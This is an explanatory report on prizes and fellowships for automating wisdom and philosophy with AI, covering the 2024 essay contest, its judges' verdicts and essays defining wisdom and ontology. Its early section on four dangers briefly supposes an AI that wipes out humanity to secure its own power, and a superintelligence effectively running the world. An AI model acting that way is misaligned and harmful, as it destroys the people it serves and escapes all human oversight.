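# Prizes, Fellowships and Funding Programs for Automating Wisdom and Philosophy

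## What the programs fund and what would count as success

Since 2023, a handful of organizations have paid people to work out how artificial intelligence could do philosophy or help people think and decide more wisely. The money has gone to essay prizes, research time for academic philosophers, and people who build software for reasoning. Some of the sums are tiny by the standards of AI research. One contest in 2024 awarded $25,000 in total. The open question is tractability, meaning how much progress more money or effort would produce.

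### Wisdom, philosophy and metaphilosophy

The working definitions come from *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), in which Owen Cotton-Barratt announced a contest he organized with AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. He defines wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". He describes an unwise plan as a series of clever steps that each follow well from the last but together lose sight of the original goal and end up conflicting with it. A charity that hires fundraisers to pay for its clinics, then closes clinics to pay for better fundraisers, would fit this description. Wisdom in this sense also includes noticing that an old way of breaking down a problem rests on a bad assumption.

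Cotton-Barratt uses "philosophy" to mean trying to find answers by thinking things through when nobody can observe the answer, which is close to the academic sense. The main practical difficulty is that such work has no ground truth, meaning a trusted correct answer to score it against, whereas a programmer can run the code and a chemist can run the reaction. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether automating wisdom and automating philosophy are one topic or two.

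Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress, and what makes philosophical reasoning good. It matters here because anyone who wants to build a machine that reasons well about philosophy has to know what good philosophical reasoning is, or at least be able to recognize it.

### Four dangers

Cotton-Barratt lists four kinds of trouble that better automated thinking might prevent. One is unwise human action, which he expects to be worst around AI itself, where people face new situations and cannot rely on experience. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* (2025), the call for a program described below, gives an example in which leaders misread a fast-moving situation, fail to coordinate, and race one another into a catastrophe.

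A narrower worry is that humans will make philosophical errors. For example, a society might have to decide whether AI systems are conscious and whether they have rights, and it might base its decisions on a bad theory of consciousness.

The other two dangers concern AI systems' own decisions. Cotton-Barratt's example of unwise AI action is a system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, regrets it. His example of AI philosophical error involves acausal trade, the idea that two agents who can never communicate might still cooperate, each by reasoning about what the other would do. If a superintelligent system were in effect running the world, it could make a very large mistake by trading this way when the idea makes no sense, or by refusing to when it does. He declined to rank the four dangers and said he would not be confident in his guesses.

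### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, raised a version of the concern about philosophical error before the contest, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He argues that a powerful AI, or a civilization of humans and AIs, would probably waste most of the future's potential if it were guided by wrong philosophical ideas. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, but people can sometimes notice that a question is strange, feel confused, and reason slowly to a principled answer. Dai thinks this slow, general-purpose method is philosophy, and that we don't yet understand it as well as we understand what it is to do mathematics or science.

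Dai divides the method of philosophy into three activities. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, evaluate existing ones, and update a hidden state of mind, based on what they have heard, that affects how they propose and evaluate next time. A machine might learn to evaluate by imitation, but there are few examples from which it could learn to propose, and nobody can observe the hidden state. One could train a model to evaluate arguments and then search for those it scores highest, but Dai sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two activities would end well.

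In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI's attempts at philosophy to the deformed hands that image generators then produced. Good examples were scarce in both cases, but people could take more photographs of hands, they understood the anatomy, and anyone could spot a sixth finger. Philosophy lacks these advantages. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai acknowledged in a later comment, though he added that leading models of the time, since replaced, still miscounted the fingers in a picture. The analogy now holds only as an argument about feedback, which implies that AI will improve more slowly at philosophy than at skills that are easy to check.

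A commenter under the same post doubted that this calls for special effort. The commenter argued that models might learn philosophical skill from the existing literature and human ratings, and that people would not willingly hand power to a system they could see was bad at philosophy, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that could not do mathematics. Dai answered that technology may advance faster than philosophy in the meantime. For example, people might gain the ability to make their present values permanent and use it to prove loyalty to a religion or ideology. He added that he treats philosophical errors differently from bad economic policies because a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy. His reply is a good argument against complacency, but it depends on how people would behave and gives no independent reason to think AI will be slow to learn philosophy.

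Sources disagree about whether it helps that philosophy needs no contact with the physical world. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* counts this as an advantage because progress could be fast. It adds that even AIs that miss the right moral answers will probably come closer to them than humans do. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argues instead that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular checks against reality, so philosophy done in isolation goes astray. The commenter was talking about humans, but people can test whether AI systems share this weakness.

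### Helping people think, or thinking for them

Most of the funded work has one of two goals, which David Manley, a University of Michigan philosopher who judged the contest, distinguished in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024). The first is to improve human thinking. A system can do this without being wise or philosophical itself, for example by mapping which objections in a debate remain unanswered. The second is to make AI systems wise, or to have them reach philosophical conclusions on our behalf.

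The entries left Manley more optimistic that people could achieve the second goal, but hesitant about whether they should want to. Much of what we call wisdom is hard to inspect, and he would rather see an AI's whole chain of reasoning than trust its hunches. But reasoning that people can see also improves their own thinking, so the two goals partly overlap. They remain separate when a system's arguments are too long or too many for people to check, or when people act on the answers without reading the reasons. Clay and Ontiveros make the optimistic case for tools in a paper for the journal *Metaphilosophy*. They think AI could affect philosophy as much as writing did, and that philosophers have an obligation, other things equal, to help develop it.

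A literature map would succeed if it saved people time, which they can test now. Showing that an AI has reached a true conclusion in ethics is harder, because it would require an independent way to recognize the truth.

### Is this just capabilities work?

Funders of AI safety try not to pay for research that simply makes AI more powerful. Work on automating philosophy might do that, since an AI that reasons well about philosophy presumably reasons well about much else. Cotton-Barratt raised this objection himself and said it may be right. He granted that wisdom is a capability and that high performance probably requires much stronger general abilities than AI had in 2024.

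His defense relies on differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He says that systems with the same general ability could be more or less wise, and he fears a world in which people can automate smart actions but not yet wise ones. On this view, money should go to work that helps wisdom keep up with general ability.

That works only if someone can advance wisdom more than everything else, and Cotton-Barratt asked for more analysis on this point. In the contest, Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed training language models in a type of deduction that they think philosophy requires. Linh Chi Nguyen, another of the judges, liked the approach but guessed, in comments AI Impacts published, that success would do net harm because the gain to philosophy wouldn't justify the advance in dangerous capabilities. Dai considers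 metaphilosophy the AI-related topic on which his own work is least likely to make things worse. He and Nguyen can both be right, since studying what good philosophy is differs from training a model in one skill it requires. The objection therefore has to be judged separately for each proposal, and it is weakest against tools that only organize what people have already written.

### Who paid for what

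The largest grant supported philosophers studying AI, which is different from automating philosophy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $1,433,000 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Good Ventures' grant record, *Center for AI Safety*, dates the award to February 2023. The money funded a fellowship for philosophers. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) had already invited applications. The fellowship is relevant here because it tests whether funding can produce conceptual progress at all.

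| Program | Year | Money | Participants | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay competition (AI Impacts) | 2024 | $25,000 in prizes | 90 entries, 14 of which won | Finished writing on automating wisdom or philosophy |
| Philosophy Fellowship, Center for AI Safety (Edson and colleagues) | January to August 2023 | $60,000 per fellow, plus student fees and a housing stipend | Philosophy PhD students and postdoctoral researchers | Time for conceptual research on AI safety |
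| Grant to the Center for AI Safety (Open Philanthropy) | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | One organization | The philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference |
| Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning (Future of Life Foundation) | July to October 2025 | $25,000 to $50,000 per fellow | Researchers and builders | Twelve weeks of work on roadmaps and prototypes |

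The second and third rows overlap, so nobody should add them up.

A prize pays for finished work, so the entrants carry the risk, and the sponsor gets to read every entry. AI Impacts received ninety entries for the price of the smallest stipend at the Future of Life Foundation. Prizes favor writing that someone can complete unpaid, before a deadline, and that impresses a panel. Cotton-Barratt conceded that his timetable was tight for thoroughly researched papers. Sponsors also have to sort through whatever arrives. Dai considered funding a prize or grants himself but held back, partly because he was unsure of any return and partly because he feared attracting people "who don't have the highest caliber of thinking".

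A fellowship sponsor selects people for their promise and pays for their time, so fellows can attempt slow or uncertain work and still get paid if it fails. What they aim for depends on the audience for their work. The Center for AI Safety wanted published conceptual research. The Future of Life Foundation described its program as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator" and planned to have fellows present to potential funders, including itself, which gives them a reason to build something they can demonstrate. With a grant to an organization, the funder backs a plan and the people running it, and lets those people choose who does the philosophy.

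### Four measures of success

The easiest measure of success is output, such as essays, papers and prototypes. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* credits its fellows with eighteen original papers, "soon to be published". The dated news list on the same page names nine drafts and four journal publications, along with four op-eds, a blog post and three media appearances. Dividing the whole grant by eighteen gives about $80,000 a paper, but the grant also paid for other things, and the average ignores differences in the papers' quality and influence. Philosophers can produce papers without making progress, so a high count shows only that money can fund philosophical activity.

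Quality is a more relevant measure, but there is no ground truth to check it against, so experts usually judge it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit and judged the contest, wanted work in the area to have better concepts, sound reasoning, and a connection to experiments or implementations. He thought the essays had one to one and a half of these on average. Stuhlmüller took the low score as a sign that there is plenty left to do, since different essays had different strengths and the subject itself did not seem to rule any of them out. The score is also consistent with the subject being hard. An essay can also be excellent because it explains clearly why the problem will resist solution, in which case high quality would count against tractability.

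Uptake means that people outside a program use what it made. It is harder to fake than a paper count, but a sponsor's continued support can easily be mistaken for outside demand. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several projects from the 2025 reasoning fellowship are continuing, in several cases with the Future of Life Foundation's own support. This shows that the projects have lasted, but not that outsiders use them. Even real use would not show that a tool improves its users' judgment, because people adopt tools that are convenient or persuasive, and a tool that made its users confidently wrong could spread widely. Slow uptake is just as ambiguous, because a sound idea may take years to reach someone who can act on it.

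Funders should care most about a program's counterfactual effect, meaning what it caused that would not have happened otherwise, but these programs are least equipped to measure it. The essay contest accepted work already published in 2024 or later, so a winning essay might have been written without the prize. Fellowships select people who already want to do the work. Elliott Thornley's draft paper on the shutdown problem (how to build AI agents that let people switch them off) appears in the 2023 fellowship's news. By spring 2025, he was leading projects in decision theory for another fellowship, according to FIG's *AI philosophy*. The earlier program may have set him on that path, or he may already have been on it. Data on what rejected applicants did next would help distinguish these possibilities.

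Even if a funder established a large counterfactual effect, it would be hard to generalize from, because it would come from the first money into a nearly empty field. Dai wrote in 2023 that virtually nobody else was interested. Early money may go to the easy ideas and leave later funders with the hard ones, or it may train the people who make later money useful. Disappointing results would be no easier to interpret, because a few thousand dollars in prize money or twelve weeks of work is a small attempt at a problem philosophers have had for centuries.

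## The 2024 essay competition and its judges' verdicts

Cotton-Barratt announced the contest on 16 April 2024, with a deadline of 14 July. Entrants could submit writing in any format and of any length, though he mainly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words. He was willing to consider a fictional business plan for a company working on the problem. He welcomed AI help if entrants disclosed it, and winners had to publish their work to collect the money. The contest was also partly a search for people, since he said the organizers might contact impressive entrants about conferences or research positions.

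### What the organizers asked for

Cotton-Barratt sorted his sample questions into four categories. Under "automation of wisdom" he asked what good thinking consists of, and how a machine could spot thinking that is smart but not wise. Under "automation of philosophy" he asked which kinds of philosophy language models do well. He also asked whether researchers could build a science of philosophy by testing models on new questions while holding back the answers.

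"Thinking ahead" covered planning, including which parts of the eventual research AI will be able to do in time, which will still need people, and whether the problem might get solved without special effort. "Ecosystems" covered institutional questions, such as whether universities, nonprofits or AI companies should do this research, and whether decision-makers would need proofs, audits or a track record before they could rightly trust an AI's advice. Funders would learn most from good answers in these last two categories, because they bear on what to fund and whether funding is needed at all.

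The judges were to assess each entry on four criteria: whether it tackled an important part of the subject, whether it contained good analysis or valuable new ideas, whether the writing was clear, succinct and appropriately careful, and whether it offered something they would be excited to see others develop. An essay could do well on all four and still be wrong or have no effect on what anybody builds or decides.

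### The panel

Cotton-Barratt coordinated the judging and planned to shortlist entries before the panel assessed them. He named five judges. Stuhlmüller had founded a nonprofit, Ought, to work on using AI to advance wisdom before large language models existed. Nguyen studies the decision theories of AI systems, the principles by which they choose. Manley had worked on semantics, ontology and epistemology. Bradford Saad, a philosopher of mind then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, had spent several years working on risks from AI, including the risk that AI agents cause catastrophes through philosophical mistakes. The fifth, Wei Dai, had argued at greater length than any other judge that philosophy would be hard to automate, but AI Impacts reported that he withdrew from the formal judging because of timing.

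At least three of the remaining four judges already thought the subject deserved attention. That made them well qualified, but people who work on a problem usually want more work on it, so the judges' general calls for more effort carry less weight than their specific complaints.

Cotton-Barratt promised that judging for the main prizes would be blind to the authors' identities "insofar as this is feasible". This was probably difficult, because entrants submitted links, some of which could lead to essays already published under the author's name. For the runner-up prizes, he allowed judges to favor people early in their careers, which required knowing something about them. Saad recused himself from one runner-up entry because he had worked with its author on related research.

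### Ninety entries and a new prize schedule

The contest drew 90 entries, only one of which was obviously written by a language model. The organizers had hoped to contact winners within four weeks of the deadline. They announced the winners publicly on 28 October, fifteen weeks after the deadline, according to links at the foot of one winning essay, Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024). Before the announcement, they sent the winners the judges' comments and gave them time to improve their essays.

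The judges gave out the full $25,000, but not in the way the rules had set out.

| Prize | Planned | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $7,000 (Rudolf Laine) |
| Second | $5,000 | $6,000 (Thane Ruthenis) |
| Third | No separate prize | $4,000 (Chris Leong) |
| Fourth | No separate prize | $3,000 (Gabriel Recchia) |
| Best in category | Four of $2,000 | None |
| Runner-up | Four of $500 | Ten of $500 |

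AI Impacts explained the change in a footnote. After long discussions, the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about how to rank them. The organizers therefore divided $20,000 among the four according to the judges' average views, and first and second prize differed by only $1,000. They spent the remaining $5,000 on extra runner-up prizes because the judges thought a good number of entries could deserve one.

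The organizers dropped the category prizes because the categories had not worked well in practice. Many entries fit several categories, and people disagreed about where to put them. The top four entries covered all four categories anyway. The organizers also wanted to keep any promise that entrants might reasonably have relied on, such as at least $2,000 for the best entry in a category. Some people probably still lost out, because the original schedule could have paid $2,000 or more to six entries and the new one paid that much to four.

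The judges' agreement on the top four is mildly reassuring about the judging. It would be more reassuring if they had reached it independently, but they discussed the entries first, and AI Impacts published no individual scores.

### Saad on theory and practice

Saad's closing statement is the most useful of the three that AI Impacts published, because he said what he believed before reading the entries and how they changed his mind.

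| Kind of work | Saad's view before reading | Saad's view after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Big theoretical insights into automating philosophy | Probably extremely difficult | More confident that they are extremely difficult |
| Narrower theoretical insights into automating philosophy | Mildly optimistic | More optimistic |
| Advancing automated philosophy without new theory | Mildly optimistic | More optimistic |
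| Automating wisdom | Somewhat skeptical that it would be fruitful | More useful theory to develop than he had expected, and worth pursuing further |

He wrote both columns after reading the essays, so the "before" column is from memory. He became more pessimistic about the most ambitious kind of project and more hopeful about everything else.

Saad's own advice reveals a weakness in his pessimism. He would like senior philosophers who have worked in several areas and on philosophical method, such as David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson, to attempt the big foundational questions together with AI researchers. He would rather non-philosophers and early-career philosophers took on narrower or more applied topics. But a three-month contest with a $10,000 first prize is much more likely to attract early-career writers than philosophers that senior. If most entrants were people he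 would not have chosen for the job, their failure to produce a grand theory is weak evidence that nobody could.

The practical work he recommended needs no theoretical breakthrough. He wanted people to use existing tools to help philosophers reason, to improve how information moves around the academic field, and to build datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning. He also wanted experiments on existing AI systems, some to test hypotheses about how well they reason philosophically and others to give small, vivid demonstrations of philosophical failures that could be catastrophic in a more powerful system.

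He asked for more comparisons of rival approaches to wisdom, and for people to try building some of them. He was not confident that the results would be useful, but he thought the attempts would at least help show whether the direction is worth pursuing. That is a reasonable argument for small grants, but not for large ones.

### Nguyen on the path to impact

The announcement has no closing statement from Nguyen, so her general view has to come from her comments on individual essays. She used the same words under both the first and second prizes to express reservations about "highly conceptual, foundational work" of this kind, because it has a fairly long way to go before it affects anything.

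The path is long because it depends on many people. Someone has to turn a definition of wisdom into something an engineer can measure or train for, a company has to want it, and the resulting system has to be in use when an important decision comes up. The work can stall at any of these stages, and AI may develop too quickly for a slow idea to matter. Nguyen did not describe these steps, but a funder would have to believe they could happen before paying for more essays like the top two.

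She still thought both essays deserved top prizes. Together they won $13,000, slightly more than half the prize money, for a kind of work whose usefulness one of the judges doubted. The judging criteria help explain why. They reward important topics, good analysis and exciting ideas, but don't cover how likely anyone is to use the result. Commenting on Recchia's short practical proposal, Nguyen said she would much prefer an unoriginal idea that has an effect to an original one that nobody is likely to implement. But she marked the proposal down because its intellectual contribution, which she was there to assess, was modest.

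Saad similarly thought that, for now, sensible and fairly simple work deserves more encouragement than attempts at theoretical insight, although he nominated Laine's essay, among others, for a top prize.

Nguyen also had doubts about the practical entries. She liked several of the proposed tools as products, but she was skeptical that one would have a big impact and thought another had little to do with making advanced AI go well. Foundational essays may take too long to matter, while tools can arrive much sooner but have little effect. An entry with either problem can still be valuable, but one that avoided both would have been more valuable than any she described.

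### Stuhlmüller on unfinished work

Stuhlmüller's first reaction was "Wow, this area really needs a lot of work". He wanted three features in the essays (better concepts, sound reasoning and a connection to experiments) and found one to one and a half on average. He suggested taking any essay, seeing which of these it lacks, and developing it in that direction until it becomes something quite different. People could also compare and combine ideas from different essays.

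He was "pretty sure" the method would work, and the revisions partly test this. Recchia's final version has more ideas about what the datasets should contain and links to a project that is building some. Ruthenis edited his essay to address complaints about its analysis and scholarship, and Leong and Laine both split theirs into parts. So a few weeks of expert comments did lead people to improve their work, but nobody knows by how much, because the judges mostly commented on the original versions. The editor of the announcement admitted not knowing how far the judges' concerns about Ruthenis's essay would still apply. A funder could find out cheaply by paying a few winners to add the missing element and asking the same judges to reread the essays.

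Stuhlmüller also said that Cotton-Barratt had posed excellent questions that none of the essays seemed to address directly, especially under "thinking ahead" and "ecosystems". The organizers remarked that all four categories were represented in the top four, but essays could probably belong to a category without answering the questions in it. Entrants chose their own categories on the submission form, and an essay about training wise advisers touches on the future without identifying which research AI could do in time. The contest left open the questions about where this research should happen and whether it would happen anyway.

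He did suggest that an essay could affect a product fairly soon if it persuaded a founder. He regularly asks himself which kind of reasoning is most worth advancing as he runs Elicit, and he knows other founders who are open to arguments about what to build. His point partly answers Nguyen, but he named no entry that had changed his plans.

### Manley on whether wise AI would help

Manley was impressed by how varied and practical the suggestions for improving human reasoning were. He became optimistic that AI systems could themselves become wise, but he was unsure whether this was desirable, partly because Delaney argued that people should prefer AIs whose careful reasoning they can check over AIs that offer wise-sounding intuitions. Manley suggested that wisdom may not be the right goal if it partly consists of judgment that nobody can explain.

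He would like to see philosophy advance, but he thinks the most pressing problem for AI to help with is alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people actually want. He guessed that tools supporting human reasoning could be quite helpful there. He was less optimistic about making AIs wise, or even good at philosophy, as a step toward solving alignment. He made an exception for systems trained to reason carefully and openly about human values, which might eventually help people design other systems to reflect those values.

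This is a judgment about value, and it can conflict with the judgment about feasibility. A funder who accepted everything Manley said would conclude that automating philosophy is more achievable than it had seemed, but would still put most of the money into tools for people. That funder would support most of the practical projects on Saad's list, but not a project to train an AI in good philosophical intuition.

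### How much weight the verdicts can bear

The judges read what a self-selected group of people wrote in a few months, mostly without pay, so the contest is better evidence of what is possible than of what is impossible. Saad praised an entrant for building a small tool to map philosophical literature, and the tool's existence shows that one person could build it. The absence of a grand theory is much weaker evidence that nobody could produce one, since someone capable of it may not have had time to enter.

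Stuhlmüller's average also has no comparison group, because no panel rated essays on another subject written under the same deadline for similar money. Essays about monetary policy might have contained one or two of his three features as well, in which case his figure would reflect essay contests in general rather than philosophy. It is unclear which essays he averaged. If the organizers followed their rules, the panel assessed only the shortlist, and the ninety entries as a whole were probably weaker.

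With four judges, the verdicts depend a good deal on what each judge has read. Saad recognized many of the interesting ideas in Ruthenis's essay from Rationalist writing, the literature of an online community devoted to better reasoning. He suspected that without that background he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality, as many academic philosophers would. He and Nguyen both urged people to read it very critically. Nguyen distinguished texts that are valuable because they provoke thought from texts rigorous enough to make a reader trust the conclusion, and she placed this one firmly in the first group. The $6,000 prize therefore means that experts found the essay stimulating, not that they believed it.

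AI Impacts said the competition's greatest success would be to prompt further thought and help the field get established a little earlier. There was at least one early sign of this under the announcement, where Leong invited people to join a related project he would be running at AI Safety Camp, a program in which teams carry out research. He may have planned the project anyway. The prize pool works out at about $280 an entry, not counting the organizers' and judges' time. The judges' detailed comments may have been among the contest's most valuable results.

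### Since 2024

The entrants and judges were thinking about the language models of 2024, which newer models have far surpassed. In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* (2026), Simon Goldstein compares his role to a heavy-handed supervisor's work with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* (2026). Because Goldstein helped so much, the article can't show how well Claude would do philosophy alone, but it does show that the judges' 2024 sense of what was feasible is a poor guide to what is feasible now.

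In a newer contest, *AI Philosophy Competition*, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley (2026) invite up to three essays per entrant on any philosophical topic. AI must have generated most of each essay, though people may give some guidance. Forethought is funding prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, plus another $5,000 for creative methods. The twelve judges named so far include Chalmers, one of the philosophers Saad had hoped would work on the subject.

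Entrants must also report how they made each essay. If the judges like one, other people can test whether the same method works again, which would be a modest start on the science of philosophy that Cotton-Barratt had asked about. The announcement mentions no human-written essays for comparison, so the judges will have to rely on their own sense of what is good.

In *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the blogger called the judges good but thought the panel leaned toward fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. The blogger suggested that the judges might decide the essays are not very good, or might find AI-assisted formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, as good as the real thing, "and then we can stop hiring formal epistemologists", as the blogger joked. Success in formal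 epistemology would be weak evidence of how well AI does in ethics or philosophy of mind, where a proof settles less of the argument, and a poor result might only mean that the entrants used AI badly. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and Goodsell and Thornley plan to announce the results at the end of January.

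## Prize essays on what wisdom and philosophy are

The top two essays of 2024 both tried to define wisdom. Two runners-up addressed whether anyone should want a wise AI and what skill a machine philosopher would need. Definitions like these help a funder if engineers can use them to decide what to build, or testers to decide what to measure, but they do harm if they lead people to build the wrong thing.

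### Laine on inherited solutions

Rudolf Laine starts from a distinction between two ways of solving a problem, direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization searches for an answer on the spot, as when a chess program lists the possible moves, plays out what might follow each one, and chooses the move that scores best. Amortized optimization does the heavy computation in advance and reuses the result, as when a program trains on a huge collection of past games until it can look at a position and produce a strong move without searching. Laine took the distinction from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, which had borrowed it from Bayesian statistics.

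Extra computing power during the game helps the searching program consider more moves or judge each one better. The trained program depends on the quality of its training data, which can come from other players' successes and failures.

Laine thinks much of what people call wisdom is amortized, meaning that it draws on solutions already found instead of a new search. Among the Fuegians, an indigenous people of South America, making an arrow takes fourteen steps, seven tools and six materials. People refined the method over generations and learned it from their elders. A wise person, for Laine, is good at using existing solutions to produce new ones. His account would explain why people associate wisdom with age and why wise advice is hard to justify. After a search, you can say that one option scored best among those you considered, but the only reason for an old farming practice may be that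 people who dropped it went hungry.

In comments AI Impacts published, Manley objected that plenty of inherited practice is foolish. One person may copy an arrow design because generations of archers improved it and a beginner is unlikely to do better, while another copies it out of superstition. Both rely on amortized optimization, so it can't be what separates the wise from the unwise. Manley thinks the difference lies in inspectable reasoning about when to trust what one has inherited. He added that some things survive without benefiting anyone, such as an idea that spreads only because it is catchy.

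Laine's hardest case for this view is manioc, a root that slowly poisons people unless they prepare it by a long traditional method. A clever skeptic might decide that plain boiling works as well, teach friends the shortcut, and fall ill twenty years later without learning why. The people who kept to the tradition did better, though they couldn't explain why. Laine says they still had a good reason to keep to it if they had noticed that people who follow traditions tend to prosper. But that is a reason for trusting tradition, which is what Manley was asking for.

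Manley was responding to an earlier draft that made a bolder claim, and in the published version the two are fairly close. Laine concedes that in a fast-changing world people need good judgment about whether past experience still applies. So amortized optimization describes where a lot of wise judgment comes from but doesn't define wisdom.

### Whether experience will still matter

If AI makes the world change faster, experience will go out of date sooner, and inherited solutions might stop mattering. Laine built a simple model of this. Let I(t) be the amount of direct problem-solving going on in the world at time t, and let A(t) be the stock of past results that are still worth using:

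A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(s, t) · I(s) ds

Here w(s, t) is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of the results from time s that are still relevant at time t. The ratio r(t) = A(t) / I(t) compares the two kinds of optimization. When r rises, precedent becomes more valuable relative to fresh thinking, and when r falls, it becomes less so. The units are arbitrary, so only changes in r mean anything. Working out the integral for three patterns of growth and three ways for knowledge to age gives these long-run values of r:

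| Amount of problem-solving | Results never go out of date | Results expire after T years | Relevance fades at rate k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Keeps rising | T | 1/k |
| Grows polynomially (for example, as t²) | Keeps rising | T | 1/k |
| Grows exponentially at rate g | 1/g | A constant below T | 1/(g + k) |

Laine says r also keeps rising when growth is polynomial and relevance fades exponentially. This appears to be a slip, because A(t) then comes close to I(t)/k, but it doesn't affect his main conclusion.

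If relevance fades at 2% a year, r settles at 50 with no growth in problem-solving, at 20 with 3% growth, and at about 3 with 30% growth. A jump in the growth rate therefore makes experience less valuable. Laine thinks the industrial revolution had this effect, and points out that parents now ask their children for advice about technology. But in every case he considers, r either levels off above zero or keeps rising, so he expects people and AIs to keep relying on accumulated knowledge even if AI greatly speeds up growth.

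This depends on the growth rate stabilizing. If growth kept accelerating without limit, r would approach zero, and Laine says the model is less useful just after AI ability jumps very fast. He also points out that someone who does a tiny share of the world's thinking but can use most of its results has much more reason to rely on them than the world as a whole does.

A bigger limitation is that the model takes w as given. In practice, somebody has to work out which old results are still relevant, and Manley thinks this judgment matters most. The model can support the claim that accumulated knowledge will stay valuable, but it doesn't help with building an AI that uses that knowledge well.

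Laine described the language models of 2024 as products of amortized optimization that did little searching. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they now also do a good deal of searching. He suggested using AIs to simulate the results of a plan. He thought the hardest strategic mistake for AI to fix would be a wrong paradigm, or a bad way of framing the whole problem. Nguyen found these practical suggestions clearly weaker than the theory, but she trusted Laine as a guide because when she thought of an objection, he usually raised it himself within a few paragraphs.

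### Ruthenis on finding new concepts

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis defines philosophical reasoning as deriving new ontologies, which is close to replacing a bad way of framing a problem. He uses "ontology" to mean a set of concepts for describing some part of the world, such as the atoms, molecules and reactions of chemistry. A good ontology is compact, predicts accurately, and works for every case in its domain. Phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning released, failed the last test. Metals gain weight when they burn, so the theory needed phlogiston to have negative mass in metals and positive mass in other materials.

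For Ruthenis, finding the concepts of nuclear physics counts as philosophical reasoning, but designing a nuclear reactor doesn't, however hard it is, because it applies an ontology that people already have. Academic philosophy tries to find such concepts for reality as a whole, and when it succeeds, a new field splits off that people can study separately, as physics and psychology did. Ruthenis uses this to explain why solved philosophical problems stop being called philosophy.

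He then tries to say mathematically when an ontology is good, using work by John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how minds form abstractions. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about some system, and let H be a proposed high-level description. H is a good description if, once you know it, the details tell you nothing more about one another:

P(Lᵢ | H and all the other details) = P(Lᵢ | H)

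It follows that the probability of all the details together, given H, is just the product of their separate probabilities.

For example, suppose a gear is equally likely to be steel or brass, and you check two small patches of it with a kit that is right 90% of the time. At first, the chance that the first patch reads "steel" is 50%. If you learn that the second patch read "steel", the chance rises to 82%, because the gear is now probably steel. But if you know that the gear is steel, the chance is 90% whatever the second patch reads. The gear's material therefore passes the test as a high-level description. The day of the week you bought the gear would fail, assuming it is unrelated to the material, because even if you knew the day, a "steel" reading on the second patch would still raise the chance from 50% to 82%.

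A complete list of the details would also satisfy the formula, since it leaves nothing to predict. Ruthenis therefore needs his separate requirement that an ontology be compact.

If this worked for philosophical concepts, it would make philosophy much more tractable, because philosophers could check a proposed concept against something besides other philosophers' opinions. Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient agents modeling the same part of the world would all arrive at roughly the same abstractions. He cites evidence that different neural networks tend to learn similar features. This gives the hypothesis some support, but it is far from showing that the networks would all converge on one concept of justice or consciousness.

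### The leaf problem and the choice of details

Manley wasn't sure how the criterion handles multiple realization, where many incompatible detailed states fit the same high-level description. For example, a tree can have exactly 10,000 leaves or exactly 10,001, but not both. The probability that something has exactly 10,000 leaves is small but above zero if we know only that it is a tree, and zero if we also know that it has exactly 10,001. The two sides of the formula are therefore unequal, even though "tree" is a good concept.

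The published essay seems to answer this. Ruthenis says that when H is "tree", each L should describe a different tree. Once you know that both are trees, the number of leaves on one gives you roughly no information about the number on another. On this reading, 10,000 and 10,001 are two possible values of one detail, so the formula never has to treat them as separate details that could both be true.

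But somebody must then have grouped the trees before looking for the concept "tree". Ruthenis calls the choice of details an open question and suggests searching for any collection that has a nontrivial H. The underlying theory has a similar gap. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who explain the same observations using different hidden variables, and they assume that the agents can agree on how to divide the observations into parts. Philosophers often disagree about that division. In ethics, for example, they disagree about whether a strong intuition counts as evidence or as a bias to correct for.

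Ruthenis runs into this in his own discussion of ethics. He thinks people can discover their values by looking for patterns in their moral feelings. Someone who dislikes stealing can imagine a theft that nobody would detect and see whether the dislike remains without the fear of punishment. He admits that an "ought" enters when people decide which feelings to include, for instance whether to leave out those of violent criminals when working out a society's values. The method summarizes the feelings people choose to include, but a lot of moral philosophy is about how to make that choice.

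The judges also doubted that the essay had defined philosophy at all. Manley thought it described one thing that philosophers do, but that other theorists do too. Physicists, for example, argue about whether strings are among the basic ingredients of the universe, which is a dispute about ontology within physics. Manley thought a question belongs to the philosophy of physics because no evidence could settle it, even in principle. This objection is more serious than the one about leaves, since a program could become very good at finding predictive concepts and still make no progress on questions that prediction can't help answer.

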